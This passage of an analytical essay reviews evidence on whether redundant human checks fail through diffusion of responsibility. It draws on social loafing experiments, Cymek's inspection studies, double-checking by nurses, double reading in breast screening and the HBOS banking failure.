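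Even so, a bystander has only the general duty to help that everyone has, whereas a safety reviewer has accepted a particular duty, is paid to carry it out and may lose her job if she doesn't. This should make her more willing to act. On the other hand, reporting a problem could delay a product launch, a deterrent that a bystander reporting a seizure doesn't face.

### Effort on a shared task

In bystander experiments, the problem is already visible, but most of a checker's work comes before that point. In early experiments on social loafing, people pulled less hard on a rope or clapped more quietly when they were with others. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, draws on Karau and Williams's 1993 meta-analysis of this research and describes the losses in effort as usually rather moderate.

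People loaf most when nobody can tell who did what, because then nobody can judge any one person's work. They loaf less when each person contributes something different, when they care about the task, or when they expect their partner to do it badly. Someone with a weak partner may try harder than they would alone.

A newer meta-analysis gives reason to doubt that people normally loaf when they work together. In *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?*, Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021) combined 622 comparisons of people's effort alone and in teams, and found no overall difference. According to the team's university, TU Dortmund (2021), earlier researchers had usually looked for either gains or losses in motivation, while this analysis included both. Whether people worked harder or less hard depended on whether the team could do without their contribution, whether they could compare themselves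 with their teammates, and whether anyone could evaluate their work. The researchers had also expected the meaningfulness of the task to matter, but it made no difference.

Torka and colleagues also found that people who worked harder in a team reported it, while people who worked less hard did not. Like the students in the seizure experiment, those who worked less hard either had not noticed or did not want to admit it.

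Some psychologists think laboratory studies make teamwork look worse than it is. Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues reviewed field studies and written-scenario studies in which people often worked harder in groups than alone. In *On the Boundary Conditions of Effort Losses and Effort Gains*, Hüffmeier, Filusch and colleagues used data on 302,576 swims in individual and relay races and found evidence that being in a team can increase effort.

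A relay swimmer is a poor model for an overseer, however, because nobody else can swim her leg and everyone can see her time. A second checker often has nothing to add because the first has already found whatever was wrong. If the second checker does miss something, it may be months before anyone knows. Given what raises or lowers effort in these studies, redundant checking is one of the settings where we would most expect people to ease off.

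### Pairs who watch at the same time

Cymek reviews the few experiments on this question, most of which had two people monitor an automated system together. In 2000 and 2001, two research teams, led by Skitka and Mosier, compared two-person crews with individuals in tasks based on flying with an autopilot. The crews detected no more autopilot failures than people working alone. The researchers suspected loafing but had measured only the failures detected, so they could not show that anyone had tried less.

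Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and Cymek's earlier *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured effort directly, by recording how often participants cross-checked an automated system's decisions in a task modelled on a chemical plant. In both studies, people cross-checked less when they had a partner. In the 2018 study, they checked so much less that the number of decisions checked by at least one member of a pair did not differ significantly from the number checked by a person alone.

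This experiment comes closer to confirming the slogan than any other on paired checkers. The loss of effort was large enough to make the second person a waste of money, but the study did not find that pairs did worse than one person.

### Pairs who check in turn

In a company, one person usually finishes a check before the next begins. The engineer tests the purchasing feature, and then the safety reviewer reads his report. Results for this arrangement are more favourable, but they depend on what the second person can see and who she is working with.

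In 1997 Conte and Jacobs asked people to look for errors in a document that someone else had already reviewed. Participants spent less time on the document and missed more errors when the first reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the first reviewer was less reliable.

Bertović (2016) asked participants to look for cracks and other defects in ultrasonic images of a copper component. People who expected a second inspector to follow them found about as many defects as people working alone. In a separate study, she told some second inspectors that the first inspector was highly experienced and gave others no such information. The first inspector had found only 66% of the defects. The two groups did equally well, which suggests that seeing a partner's mistakes matters more than hearing that he is good. That study had no group working alone, so it could not show whether both groups had made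 slightly less effort than they would have alone.

Cymek and Manzey (2022) gave participants three tasks to do at once, one of which was checking the quality of chemicals. When the second checker could not see the first checker's results (a blinded check), neither checker worked less than a person alone. When the second checker could see the ratings of a highly reliable partner (a nonblinded check), she did much less checking than a person alone and found fewer defects herself, but the first checker did not work less.

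The second checkers also put no more effort into the parallel task that was theirs alone. This counts against the most charitable explanation, that they were moving their effort to where it would do more good. But in both arrangements, the two partners together checked more chemicals and found more defects than one person did.

### The mammogram experiments

Cymek then tested whether the same thing would happen when people had only one task. Her two experiments, at the Technical University of Berlin, imitated how radiologists check mammograms for cancer. Participants searched grainy images for the letter E and ignored the letter F. Each image was blurred until they moved a sharpening window over it with the mouse, which let Cymek record how much of it they looked at and for how long. The 320 images contained 36 targets, nine in each block of 80. To create some time pressure, the frame around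 each set of four images turned yellow after 24 seconds and pink after 36, though participants could keep searching.

In the blinded experiment, 20 people worked alone, 19 believed they were the first of two inspectors, and 21 believed they were the second. Partners logged in together and saw an icon suggesting that their computers were exchanging work, although the computers were not connected. Cymek told them that their partner would not see their results and that only the pair's joint performance would count. Each person was also duplicating a stranger's work, so these were good conditions for loafing.

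There was no sign that anyone loafed. On average, all three groups uncovered 87% to 90% of the image area, and their search times did not differ significantly. Out of nine targets per block, people working alone found 3.6, first inspectors 4.5 and second inspectors 4.1, differences that could easily be due to chance. Cymek then paired the results of first and second inspectors and counted every target that either had found. These pairs found 70.9% of targets, compared with 39.8% for people working alone.

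If two people working independently each find 39.8% of targets, the redundancy formula predicts that together they will find about 64% (Cymek gives 65%). The teams did slightly better than this because their members individually found somewhat more than 39.8%. Using the members' own detection rates, the formula predicts 73%, a little more than the teams achieved. One would expect a small shortfall like this if some targets were hard for everybody.

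In the nonblinded experiment, each of the three groups had 19 people. First inspectors knew that their partner would see their marks. Second inspectors saw marks that they believed were their partner's but that came from a script. For three blocks the script marked every target correctly, so the second inspector had nothing to add. In the last block it marked none of them. Cymek designed this to imitate a reliable colleague who becomes tired or distracted.

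| | Seconds per image | Image area uncovered | Targets found in last block (of 9) | False alarms in whole experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.6 | 89% | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| First inspector | 8.9 | 91% | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Second inspector | 7.0 | 87% | 3.1 | 0.4 |
| Team | 16.0 | 98% | 6.1 | 4.3 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors. But they did not differ significantly from people working alone in time, area or targets found, so the gap does not show loafing, which means doing less than one would alone. About two thirds of the gap comes from first inspectors taking longer than people working alone, though that increase narrowly missed statistical significance. If the increase is real, knowing that a colleague would see their work made first inspectors more careful.

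The last block is the most informative because it tests whether people who have come to trust a partner stop looking for themselves. Second inspectors who had just seen 27 targets marked correctly still found about a third of the nine that their partner had apparently missed, almost as many as people working alone. Teams found 67% of the targets, while people working alone found 36%. The redundancy formula predicts 59% for two people with that solo rate, and Cymek gives 63%, so the teams exceeded both figures.

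These team scores are partly artificial because the second inspectors never saw the marks of the real first inspectors, who found fewer than half of the targets. A second inspector who saw those marks would have noticed some of her partner's misses much sooner, and Cymek thinks she might have worked harder as a result. She might also have unmarked some of his false alarms, but the script included none, so the experiment could not show this.

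Teams made more false alarms than individuals in both experiments, 3.0 against 1.6 in the blinded one and 4.3 against 1.6 in the nonblinded one. These numbers are small for 320 images. But where a false alarm is as harmful as a miss, an extra checker may not be worth having even if she catches more problems. For a company, a false alarm could mean delaying a safe product.

Each experiment had about 60 participants aged between 20 and 40, most of them students, working for about an hour. Cymek chose the number of participants to detect large differences between groups, so a small loss of effort could have gone unnoticed where she found "no significant difference". But a small loss would not prove the slogan right, because a pair would do worse than someone who finds 39.8% of targets only if each member found fewer than about 22%. The people in the blinded teams found at least 45% on average,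 so the experiment is fairly strong evidence against a loss that large, at least in this setting.

The comparison between a team and one person also favors the team, which spent about twice as long on each image. Some of the team's advantage may come from that extra time. People working alone missed most of the targets even though they had uncovered nearly 90% of the image area, and Cymek thinks less time pressure would have helped. Nobody in these experiments worked alone for twice as long, so the results don't show whether a manager should hire a second inspector or give the first one more time.

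### Why some pairs eased off

People clearly made less effort when two of them watched an automated system together, and when a second checker with several tasks could see a reliable partner's results. Effort did not fall in either of the blinded experiments. No single experiment varied all the conditions that might explain this difference, so any explanation relies on comparing studies that differed in several ways at once.

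One possible reason for the difference between joint monitoring and checking in turn is that people who monitor together can each assume the other is watching at any given moment, while people who check in turn must each get through all of their own work. But the experiments on joint monitoring also used a different task, in which an automated system had already made the decisions, and participants may have trusted the system as well as their partner.

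Seeing a partner's results seems to reduce effort more when people are busy. In Cymek and Manzey's experiments with the chemical task, the second checker put in much less effort when she could see the first checker's results. In the mammogram task, seeing them did not clearly reduce her effort below that of a person working alone. Cymek suggests that the heavier workload in the earlier experiments explains the difference. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in what the second checker was shown. In the chemical task she learned only that a product was faulty, and had to go through all its measurements to confirm this. In the mammogram task she saw the exact spot, which made it easier to confirm the marked targets and skim the rest. Cymek had thought this could make loafing worse, but it doesn't seem to have done so.

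A partner's reliability affects both how likely a checker is to ease off and how much harm that does. If the first checker catches 95% of faults, a second checker who lets her own catch rate fall from 70% to 35% reduces the share the pair catches from 98.5% to about 97%. If the first checker catches only 40%, the same drop reduces the pair's share from 82% to 61%. Someone who eases off only behind partners who really are reliable does little damage, but she may misjudge her partner or fail to notice that his work has got worse. In the mammogram experiment, second inspectors seemed to notice, since the area they uncovered held steady or rose slightly in the last block, while it fell for everyone else. But they were looking for a single letter, and could see for themselves when it was there and the first inspector had not marked it.

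The safety reviewer in the purchasing example has a harder job. She reads the engineer's report before she begins, has other products to review and has good reason to think the engineer is competent. Cymek and Manzey's second checkers did less under much the same conditions. She may also go months without learning whether his reports were complete. Cymek expects that loafing could be greater in real workplaces, where people may feel less observed than in a laboratory, and that adding a third person might increase it further.

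## Does a second check catch more errors in hospitals?

Most participants in Cymek's experiments were students looking for a letter, and nobody was harmed if they missed it. Hospital checkers are trained for the work, and an error they miss can kill a patient. Hospitals also record what doctors order and often what happens next, so researchers can compare one checker with two.

A second check might add little because the two people relied on each other, because they skipped it, or because there were few errors left to find. Only reliance on each other would support the objection to layered oversight.

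### How two nurses check a dose

In many hospitals, a nurse must ask a second nurse to check a risky medicine before giving it. The second nurse compares the medicine with the prescription, repeats any calculation, and confirms who the patient is. In an independent, or blinded, double check, the second nurse does this without hearing what the first concluded. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second something about what to expect. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) quotes an English medication safety officer who contrasted asking a colleague "can you check this morphine?" with asking "what is this?"

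Halligan and colleagues obtained usable policies from 82 English hospital trusts. All the policies required a double check for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, and 78% required one for every medicine given to a child. But only 63% mentioned that the check must be independent, and only 26% explained how to make it independent or why that mattered. The researchers also surveyed 48 medication safety officers, and just 4% thought that staff always followed the policy. One officer worried that each nurse relies more on the other's check than on their own, which creates a false sense of security, and believed that single checks were safer. Although this is one person's opinion, it is almost exactly the objection to layered oversight.

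### Comparing one nurse with two

The best-known comparison is a trial in three wards of an Australian geriatric unit, which Kruse and colleagues published in 1992. One ward switched from double to single checks, another switched from single to double, and the third used double checks throughout. Over 46 weeks, nurses gave 129,234 doses of medicines that patients swallowed, inhaled or put on their skin. The error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks.

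That is a fall of 29%, or one fewer error for about every 1,200 doses. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018) point out in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* that the trial's researchers doubted that so small a difference mattered clinically.

The same result could have occurred whether or not the first nurse was less careful when she had a partner. If she was equally careful, the second nurse caught 29% of her errors. But if she was less careful and made, for example, 4 errors per 1,000 doses instead of 2.98, the second nurse would have had to catch 47% of them to reach the same final rate of 2.12. To distinguish these cases, someone would have had to count the errors before the second nurse checked.

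The trial also probably missed most errors. Koyama and colleagues note in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) that it took errors from patients' charts and voluntary incident reports, which miss many. Halligan and colleagues cite an error rate of 5.6% for medicines taken by mouth, about twenty times the rate in the trial, though different definitions may explain part of that gap. If working in pairs made nurses more or less willing to report a mistake, the recorded rate could have changed without patients being any safer. Errors also fell on all three wards during the study, perhaps because staff knew that researchers were watching.

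Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies that measured either the effect of double checks or how often nurses did them, and rated three as good. One of the three, a study of 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, linked double checks to 56% lower odds of an error. Another found no statistically significant difference, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the procedure. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The reviewers found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors.

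Although the evidence is insufficient, the good study without a significant result still found large differences in how often nurses noticed errors. In this 2018 simulation by Douglass and colleagues, 43 pairs of nurses treated a simulated patient, and the researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Among pairs who had to double-check, 33% noticed the wrong dose and all noticed the wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% of the other pairs. With so few pairs, the differences could be partly luck. The two groups also handled different drugs, insulin and a sedative, and nurses may be warier of insulin whatever the policy.

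The simulation contains some evidence of people interfering with each other. In some of the pairs who double-checked, the first nurse voiced a concern and the second wrongly reassured her or hurried her along. A nurse working alone might have stopped to investigate. Even so, more of the double-checking pairs noticed the errors overall.

In a larger trial of 5,238 insulin injections, double checks seemed to lower the odds of an error by 28%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the same nurses giving many of the injections. They also counted errors from anonymous self-reports in the double-check group but from medical records in the other group, so some of the apparent benefit could have come from nurses not reporting mistakes.

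The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit organisation, accepted that good studies were scarce. It still recommended independent checks in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, provided that hospitals used them judiciously. This is reasonable when an error could be fatal and a check takes a few minutes, but it is harder to defend for a hospital that double-checks nearly everything.

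### Two nurses, but one check

The most informative study of ordinary practice took place at a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses and noted how they did each check. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared what the children received with their charts.

Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses and included a flow chart showing how to do one. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of them, or 1%. They did a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the rest.

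| | Second check required | Second check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses with a completed second check | 93.5% | 26% |
| Errors per 100 doses with a second check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |

Where policy required a second check, it made no detectable difference. Skipped checks cannot be the main reason, since nurses completed a second check for more than 90% of doses. There were also plenty of errors to find, though many were probably minor, because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy.

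Reliance on a colleague is therefore a plausible explanation for missed errors, though priming can cause the same failure even when the second nurse tries just as hard. A nurse who has just heard that a syringe holds 5 milligrams may look at it carefully and still see what she expects. If the first nurse was wrong, this is a common-cause failure. The observers could see that one nurse had told the other what to expect, but not how hard the second nurse then tried.

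Some errors may also have happened after the second nurse finished, or in a step she didn't check. The doses without a completed check were not a random sample. If nurses tended to skip the check for doses that seemed simple, the double-checked doses would have been harder, which could hide a real benefit. The researchers adjusted for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and wards, but the result was still consistent with anything from 35% lower odds of an error to 21% higher.

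When the check was optional, double-checked doses had fewer errors, mainly because fewer were the wrong dose. Nurses were more likely to ask for a check if they had less than two years' experience or were not doing something else at the same time. A nurse who asks for help because she is unsure gives her colleague a real question to answer, which may be why the optional checks worked better. But nurses who had time to ask may already have been more careful. Nearly all of the optional checks were primed too, so priming does not always make a second check useless.

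Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Halligan and colleagues estimated that the checks cost this 340-bed hospital about £1.3 million a year, though only 1% of them were independent as intended.

### Checks that nobody quite did

Elsewhere, nurses do skip the check or large parts of it. In the studies that Koyama and colleagues reviewed, adherence on adult wards ranged from 52% to 97%. At one British children's hospital, nurses completed 11 of the 15 steps at least 90% of the time, but followed the procedure for the dose calculation only 30% of the time. Repeating a calculation takes more work than glancing at a label, but it is also the step where a second person would seem most useful.

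In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025) watched 86 pairs of staff from a Swiss geriatric department prepare morphine for a mannequin. The researchers had hidden four errors in the room, such as an expired bottle and a wristband that did not match the patient's record. They also listed seven steps that a proper double check should include, and the median pair did one of them. Just under half of the pairs checked the dose together, 24% checked the patient's identity and 9% checked how the drug should enter the body. Between 37% and 45% of pairs missed each hidden error.

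This happened in a training exercise on safe checking, with two assessors in the room, so lack of supervision is a poor explanation. The pairs may have thought a separate check was pointless because they had prepared the drug together. Since nobody did the exercise alone, the results cannot show whether one person would have found more or fewer of the errors.

In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, observers recorded 29 errors that staff had made before the double check began and could still have stopped. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step and passed it, while in the other 15 their check seems not to have covered that step. About half of these errors would therefore have reached the patient even if the nurses had been more careful with the steps they did check.

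Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses leave out steps when double-checking mostly because of interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and having no second nurse to ask. They concluded that the working environment explains most of the problem. Reminders, training and barcode systems seemed to help, but only four of the studies had looked at such remedies.

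Another reason on their list, a belief that the check is unnecessary, is closer to diffusion of responsibility. Zhao and colleagues cite interviews in which nurses under time pressure described skipping checks when they felt confident in their own accuracy and their colleagues'. Nurses may therefore skip a check because they are relying on someone else. An observer who records only that the check did not happen cannot tell whether the cause was this reliance or a shortage of staff.

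Schwappach and colleagues surveyed 274 oncology nurses at three Swiss hospitals. Of these, 15% agreed that they sometimes relied too much on the second person, and 30% said that some of their colleagues did. The 15% is probably too low, because people who become less careful often don't notice or admit it. But 66% said they were especially vigilant when a medicine required a double check, because they assumed it must be dangerous. Although double checking leads some nurses to relax, it may make others more careful, and the survey did not measure which effect is larger.

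If double checks make nurses careless, errors should fall when hospitals drop them. A cancer centre in Singapore ended mandatory double checks after staff complained that the checks had become a ritual. It recorded six to eight errors a year before the change and four afterwards. An Australian hospital recorded four errors in seven months of double checks and five in seven months of single checks. Neither hospital recorded a large rise in errors, but the numbers are far too small to show much, and both hospitals counted only reported incidents.

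Hospital records can also make double checks look better than they are. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* (Machado, Henrique and colleagues, 2024) examined 452 antibiotic prescriptions at a hospital in Rio de Janeiro. Patients missed at least one dose on 4% of the prescriptions that a nurse had marked as double-checked and on 14% of the others. That is a reduction of 70%, although Machado and colleagues describe it as 30%. They counted a dose as missed if nobody had recorded giving it. A nurse who keeps careful records would be more likely both to note the double check and to record every dose, even if the check itself did nothing.

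Differences between wards are also hard to interpret. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, found that units where a second nurse checked only the preparation of high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that checked every drug. Yet units with no second check did not clearly differ from units that checked every drug. Checking some drugs is unlikely to be worse than checking none, so it is more likely that some units had introduced checks because of past errors or were more willing to report errors.

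### Two readers for one mammogram

In breast screening in England, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms, and if they disagree, a third reader or a panel usually decides whether to call her back for more tests. Breast screening has two features that medication checks usually lack: the second reader can work without seeing the first reader's opinion, and later tests show which of the women called back had cancer.

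*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson et al., 2018) analysed a year of results for 805,206 women. Screening found 7,055 cancers, and only the second reader had flagged the mammogram in 627 of them (9%), or about one for every 1,300 women screened. The first readers had already flagged most of the cancers that screening found, so even an excellent second reader could add few more. The extra cancers tended to be smaller and less advanced, so some might never have harmed the woman, while others may have been caught at the best possible time.

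With a second reader, the programme found more cancers than the first readers had and called back fewer women, so it must also have produced fewer false alarms. The first reader alone would have called back 4.8% of the women, compared with 4.1% after disagreements between the two readers had been settled. If either reader's opinion had been enough, 6.2% would have been called back, and the second reader could easily have added false alarms. The improvement therefore depended on having a way to resolve disagreements, which Cymek's laboratory teams lacked.

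Some English breast screening centres let the second reader see the first reader's decision, while others hide it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2022) compared the two groups using data on about 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to call a woman back, a second reader who could see this was more likely to agree. Centres that hid the decision called back slightly fewer women, with no clear difference in the number of cancers found.

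So second readers seemed to rely on their colleagues, but the observed harm was unnecessary tests. If a second reader goes along with a doubtful recall, there is no disagreement to settle, and a woman who might have been spared more tests has to come back. But the centres chose their own arrangements and may have differed in other ways that affected the results.

The English figures do not show whether first readers were less careful because they all knew that somebody else would examine the same images. If they were, a person reading alone would have caught some of the 627 cancers credited to the second reader. Comparing England with the United States, where radiologists usually read alone, would not settle the question, because radiologists in the two countries also differ in their training, how often they screen each woman and their fear of lawsuits. A fair test would tell some first readers,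 chosen at random, that no second reader would follow, and then have someone read the images again without telling them, to protect the women.

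## Did layered oversight fail in banks because responsibility was shared?

Large banks fail too rarely for researchers to compare forms of oversight the way hospitals can compare thousands of doses checked by one nurse with thousands checked by two. Much of the evidence about banks therefore comes from inquiries into single failures, each with many possible causes. The investigators also know from the start that oversight didn't work, which makes it tempting to blame whatever form of oversight the bank had.

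### What the parliamentary commission concluded

The UK Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in July 2012, after the scandal over banks' manipulation of the benchmark interest rate LIBOR. The commission's report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), concluded that many banks had adopted the three lines model with active encouragement from regulators, and that the model appeared to have promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". The report found that responsibilities had become blurred and accountability diluted. It also found that staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge front-line staff, and that much of the work had become box-ticking.

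Only the blurring and the dilution are clearly about sharing, since a lone overseer can also lack status or tick boxes.

The Commission was harsher about senior executives, who had mostly pleaded ignorance. Those who couldn't do so argued that everyone had been party to the decision, so nobody in particular was to blame. The Commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after Agatha Christie's novel in which the suspects turn out to have committed the murder together. In a parliamentary debate that December, which Parallel Parliament's *Banking* (2013) reproduces, one speaker called the plea of ignorance the "Macavity defence", after T. S. Eliot's cat, who is never at the scene of the crime. Unlike the Orient Express defence, the Macavity defence doesn't depend on shared responsibility, because an executive with sole charge of a business could still say he hadn't known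 what his traders were doing.

The Commission also thought that executives had been less careful because they expected to escape blame. They knew nobody would punish them for risks they couldn't see, so they had a reason not to look. This would link two otherwise separate claims in the slogan, that people try less and that they avoid blame. It is plausible, but much of the evidence is what executives said when they had to explain a disaster. An executive who had known about a risk would have had good reason to deny it, so it is hard to tell whether executives had avoided finding out or were lying.

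The Commission's clearest example of two parties relying on each other involved banks and their regulators, not the three lines. Banks had mis-sold payment protection insurance (PPI) on a huge scale. In the Commission's account, they kept to their own narrow reading of the regulator's detailed rules and "appeared to outsource their responsibility to the regulator". Regulators accepted this narrow compliance as evidence of prudent conduct. The engineer and the safety reviewer in the purchasing example similarly each take the other's work as a sign that all is well. But banks also rewarded staff for selling and put pressure on those who didn't, so they might have sold PPI just as badly with no regulator to rely on.

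The Commission wanted the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit to have direct access to the board and much stronger protection for their independence. It did not recommend fewer layers, but it did want banks to assign each key responsibility to a named senior person, a recommendation that led to the Senior Managers Regime.

### What the three lines did at HBOS

HBOS, formed in 2001 by the merger of Halifax and Bank of Scotland, is the best documented of the British failures. On 1 October 2008 it was close to being unable to pay its debts and asked the Bank of England for emergency loans. *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), a report by the FCA and PRA, which had replaced the FSA, found that a shortage of cash triggered the failure, but that doubts about the bank's solvency lay behind much of it. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the parliamentary commission thought bad lending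 would probably have made HBOS insolvent even without the funding problems of the financial crisis.

The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012) covers HBOS's Corporate Division, the riskiest part of the group, from January 2006 to December 2008. On paper, HBOS had a three lines model. The divisions formed the first line, and Corporate had its own risk staff. The second line, at group level, included Group Risk and Group Finance, but also the executive committee and the group chief executive, who were responsible for the bank's profits as well as its risks. Internal audit and the board's audit committee formed the third line.

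About three quarters of Corporate's lending was "sub-investment grade", meaning that rating agencies would consider the borrowers speculative. Corporate also lent heavily to the property industry and to a small number of very large borrowers, and its exposure to both grew quickly.

| Corporate Division | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial property loans | £44.4 billion (start of 2006) | £68.1 billion (end of 2008) |
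| Thirty largest exposures | £19.2 billion (start of 2006) | £34.1 billion (March 2008) |
| Shares and other risk capital | £2.3 billion (start of 2006) | £5.5 billion (August 2008) |
| Approvals of lending above £75 million | 199 (in 2006) | 361 (in 2007) |

A single committee had to approve each of these very large loans. In 2007 it approved more than one every working day, at an average of £266 million each. As other lenders withdrew from these markets that year, Corporate tried to win their customers.

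The first line knew a good deal about the danger. People within the bank recognised that the economy was at or near its peak, and the FSA found that Corporate expanded despite known weaknesses in its controls. From April 2008 several large loans were clearly in trouble. Corporate's risk staff and the bank's external auditors both warned that the division was setting aside too little money for loans that borrowers might not repay, but the bank disregarded them. In February 2009, after taking over HBOS, Lloyds raised the estimated losses on these loans from £3.3 billion to about £7 billion, partly because it judged them more cautiously and partly because the economy had got worse.

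The FSA found that Group Risk, the second line, failed to oversee Corporate effectively. *Case study*, by the law firm Bright Law, quotes an explanation from the parliamentary commission's report on HBOS. HBOS gave its divisions considerable independence, and its senior managers had come mainly from Halifax and retail banking. They understood corporate lending less well, so they depended more on the managers doing it. The FSA also criticised the quality and scope of the work done by internal audit, the third line, but did not say what the auditors had believed about other people's work.

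The FSA concluded that the group functions were too weak to compensate for Corporate's own poor controls. But this leaves open whether Group Risk and internal audit had relaxed because Corporate had its own risk staff, or would have been just as ineffective without that staff.

Most of what went wrong doesn't look like diffusion of responsibility, because it could have happened even if no overseer had known about the others. Corporate's risk staff and the external auditors would still have warned the bank, and the bank could still have ignored them. Group managers would still have known too little about corporate lending to judge it for themselves. They relied on the division they were overseeing, not on another overseer.

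One episode fits the slogan better. The notice as first published left out the details of "the Reading Incident", but by 2017 a fuller version included them. According to Financial Institutions News (2017), a senior member of staff had been approving actions beyond his authority for years. The FSA found ineffective oversight, controls and culture in the first line, a failure to identify the problem in the second, and failures of audit and risk work in the third. All three lines had missed the same problem for a long time, which is consistent with the slogan, but unrelated weaknesses in their checks could have had the same result. A list of each line's failings can't show which explanation is right. An investigator would need to know whether someone in Group Risk had noticed a warning sign and left it for internal audit.

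### Risks that belonged to nobody

There is better evidence that some of HBOS's risks had no owner. *Governance lessons from the new report on HBOS's demise*, by the law firm MinterEllison, summarises the official findings. HBOS had no clear statement of how much risk the whole group would accept, and it couldn't add up risks across the group. The group assembled its strategy from plans that each division made for itself. Discussions of risk tended to turn into discussions of performance targets.

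This matters because the divisions' risks were connected. By April 2008, residential and commercial property accounted for 72% of HBOS's total assets. A fall in property prices would hurt both the mortgage and corporate businesses, so a loan book that looked tolerable to one division could be dangerous for the group. The FSA found the same weakness within the Corporate division, where managers paid too little attention to risk across the whole portfolio.

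HBOS had neither a limit on the group's total exposure nor the means of measuring against one. In the terms of the guard and checker models, it had too little overlap here. Nobody had put less effort into measuring the total because they trusted a colleague to do it well. Critics are right to call this blurred responsibility, but removing a layer would not have helped, because HBOS needed someone with a clear duty to look at the total.

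### What the overseers could see

Corporate also had a separate unit for troubled loans, and the FSA found that it consistently moved loans there too late. This hid the full extent of the problem from the group board, the group's control functions, the auditors and the regulators. The late transfers were a common cause of failure for all four, and a fifth overseer relying on the same classifications would have done little good.

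The transfers also illustrate the point Schuett took from Zhivitskaya, that a second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Zhivitskaya treats information as the core of oversight. She found that supplying overseers with accurate and comprehensive information was a "continuous struggle". People inside the firms had to turn large amounts of data into something a board could use, which took repeated exchanges rather than a single report. She describes this as the more speculative part of her thesis.

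The 15 non-executive directors she interviewed, who sit on boards without running the business, were also unsure of their own role. Members of risk committees were still "feeling their way" towards a settled idea of it, while shareholders, regulators and managers all made claims on them. Regulators had also made boards responsible for more. A director could miss a risk because she thought it belonged to management. A diligent director who knew her duty could also miss one because the report she received left it out. Zhivitskaya found evidence of both uncertainty about roles and difficulty with information, but she didn't measure how often either led to a missed risk.

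HBOS's outside overseers saw more than the late transfers might suggest. In March 2005 an internal FSA document called commercial property a source of concern and noted that HBOS was one of the two banks whose lending was growing fastest. In January 2008 the external auditor, KPMG, told the FSA that Corporate was slow to recognise particular losses and tended to be optimistic. The FSA raised its score for HBOS's credit risk to "High" that April. On 1 September, KPMG said it would be "a lot tougher" on Corporate's estimates this time.

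By then several overseers had known about the optimism for months. They may have been in a volunteer's dilemma, each waiting for someone else to confront an important bank. They may also have been honestly unsure, because estimating future loan losses requires judgement, and the FSA accepted that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the full severity of the crisis early on. Either way, they delayed, as in Weesie's version of the dilemma, and HBOS asked for emergency loans one month after KPMG promised to be tougher.

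The FSA had not neglected HBOS in any obvious way. *The failure of HBOS plc* counts more than 400 scheduled meetings with the bank from 2005 to 2008, compared with an average of 204 for similar banks. HBOS had more meetings mainly because its divisions were so separate that supervisors had to visit each one as well as the group. The FSA's team for HBOS was only about as large as its team for the Royal Bank of Scotland, and part of the HBOS team worked on insurance. These facts give little support to the slogan's explanation, that all this contact achieved little because there was so much of it.

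Staff turnover was a more serious problem. Of the seven people on the wider supervision team in January 2005, six had left by June 2006. Of the seven on the team in June 2006, five had left by the end of April 2007. Some records were also poor. If two supervisors found the same problem a year apart, it might be that nobody would connect their findings. The supervisors shared a duty in a sense, but they held it one after another, so the later ones could not rely on the earlier ones, who had already left.

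### Whether the model made people feel safe

The HBOS records give some support to the Commission's remark about a misplaced sense of security. At the meeting on 1 September 2008, KPMG told the FSA that HBOS had good governance and that its framework was "better than elsewhere". KPMG also had concerns about culture and controls in Corporate, the division with the most risk. KPMG could approve of the bank's committees and reporting lines and still worry about its loans, but the loans mattered more in this case.

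The Commission's explanation, a false sense of security, also requires that people took more risk because they felt safe. The FSA's findings count against this, at least partly. The Corporate division kept growing despite control weaknesses that people in the bank knew about, and managers who lend knowing that the controls are poor aren't relying on them. The board may have been more confident than the division, but the FSA's findings do not establish that the three lines led the board to approve loans it would otherwise have refused.

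Managers elsewhere also seem to have had little faith in the model after the crisis. The consultancy Oliver Wyman called it "pervasive but unloved" among its clients, and said that few senior managers would trust it when their own livelihoods were at stake. Oliver Wyman blames the model's poor results on this reluctance to commit to it, whereas the Commission complained that banks trusted the model too much. Both could be right if banks trusted the model before the crisis and lost confidence in it because of the crisis. But Oliver Wyman advises on risk governance, so it has an interest in telling clients to commit more fully.

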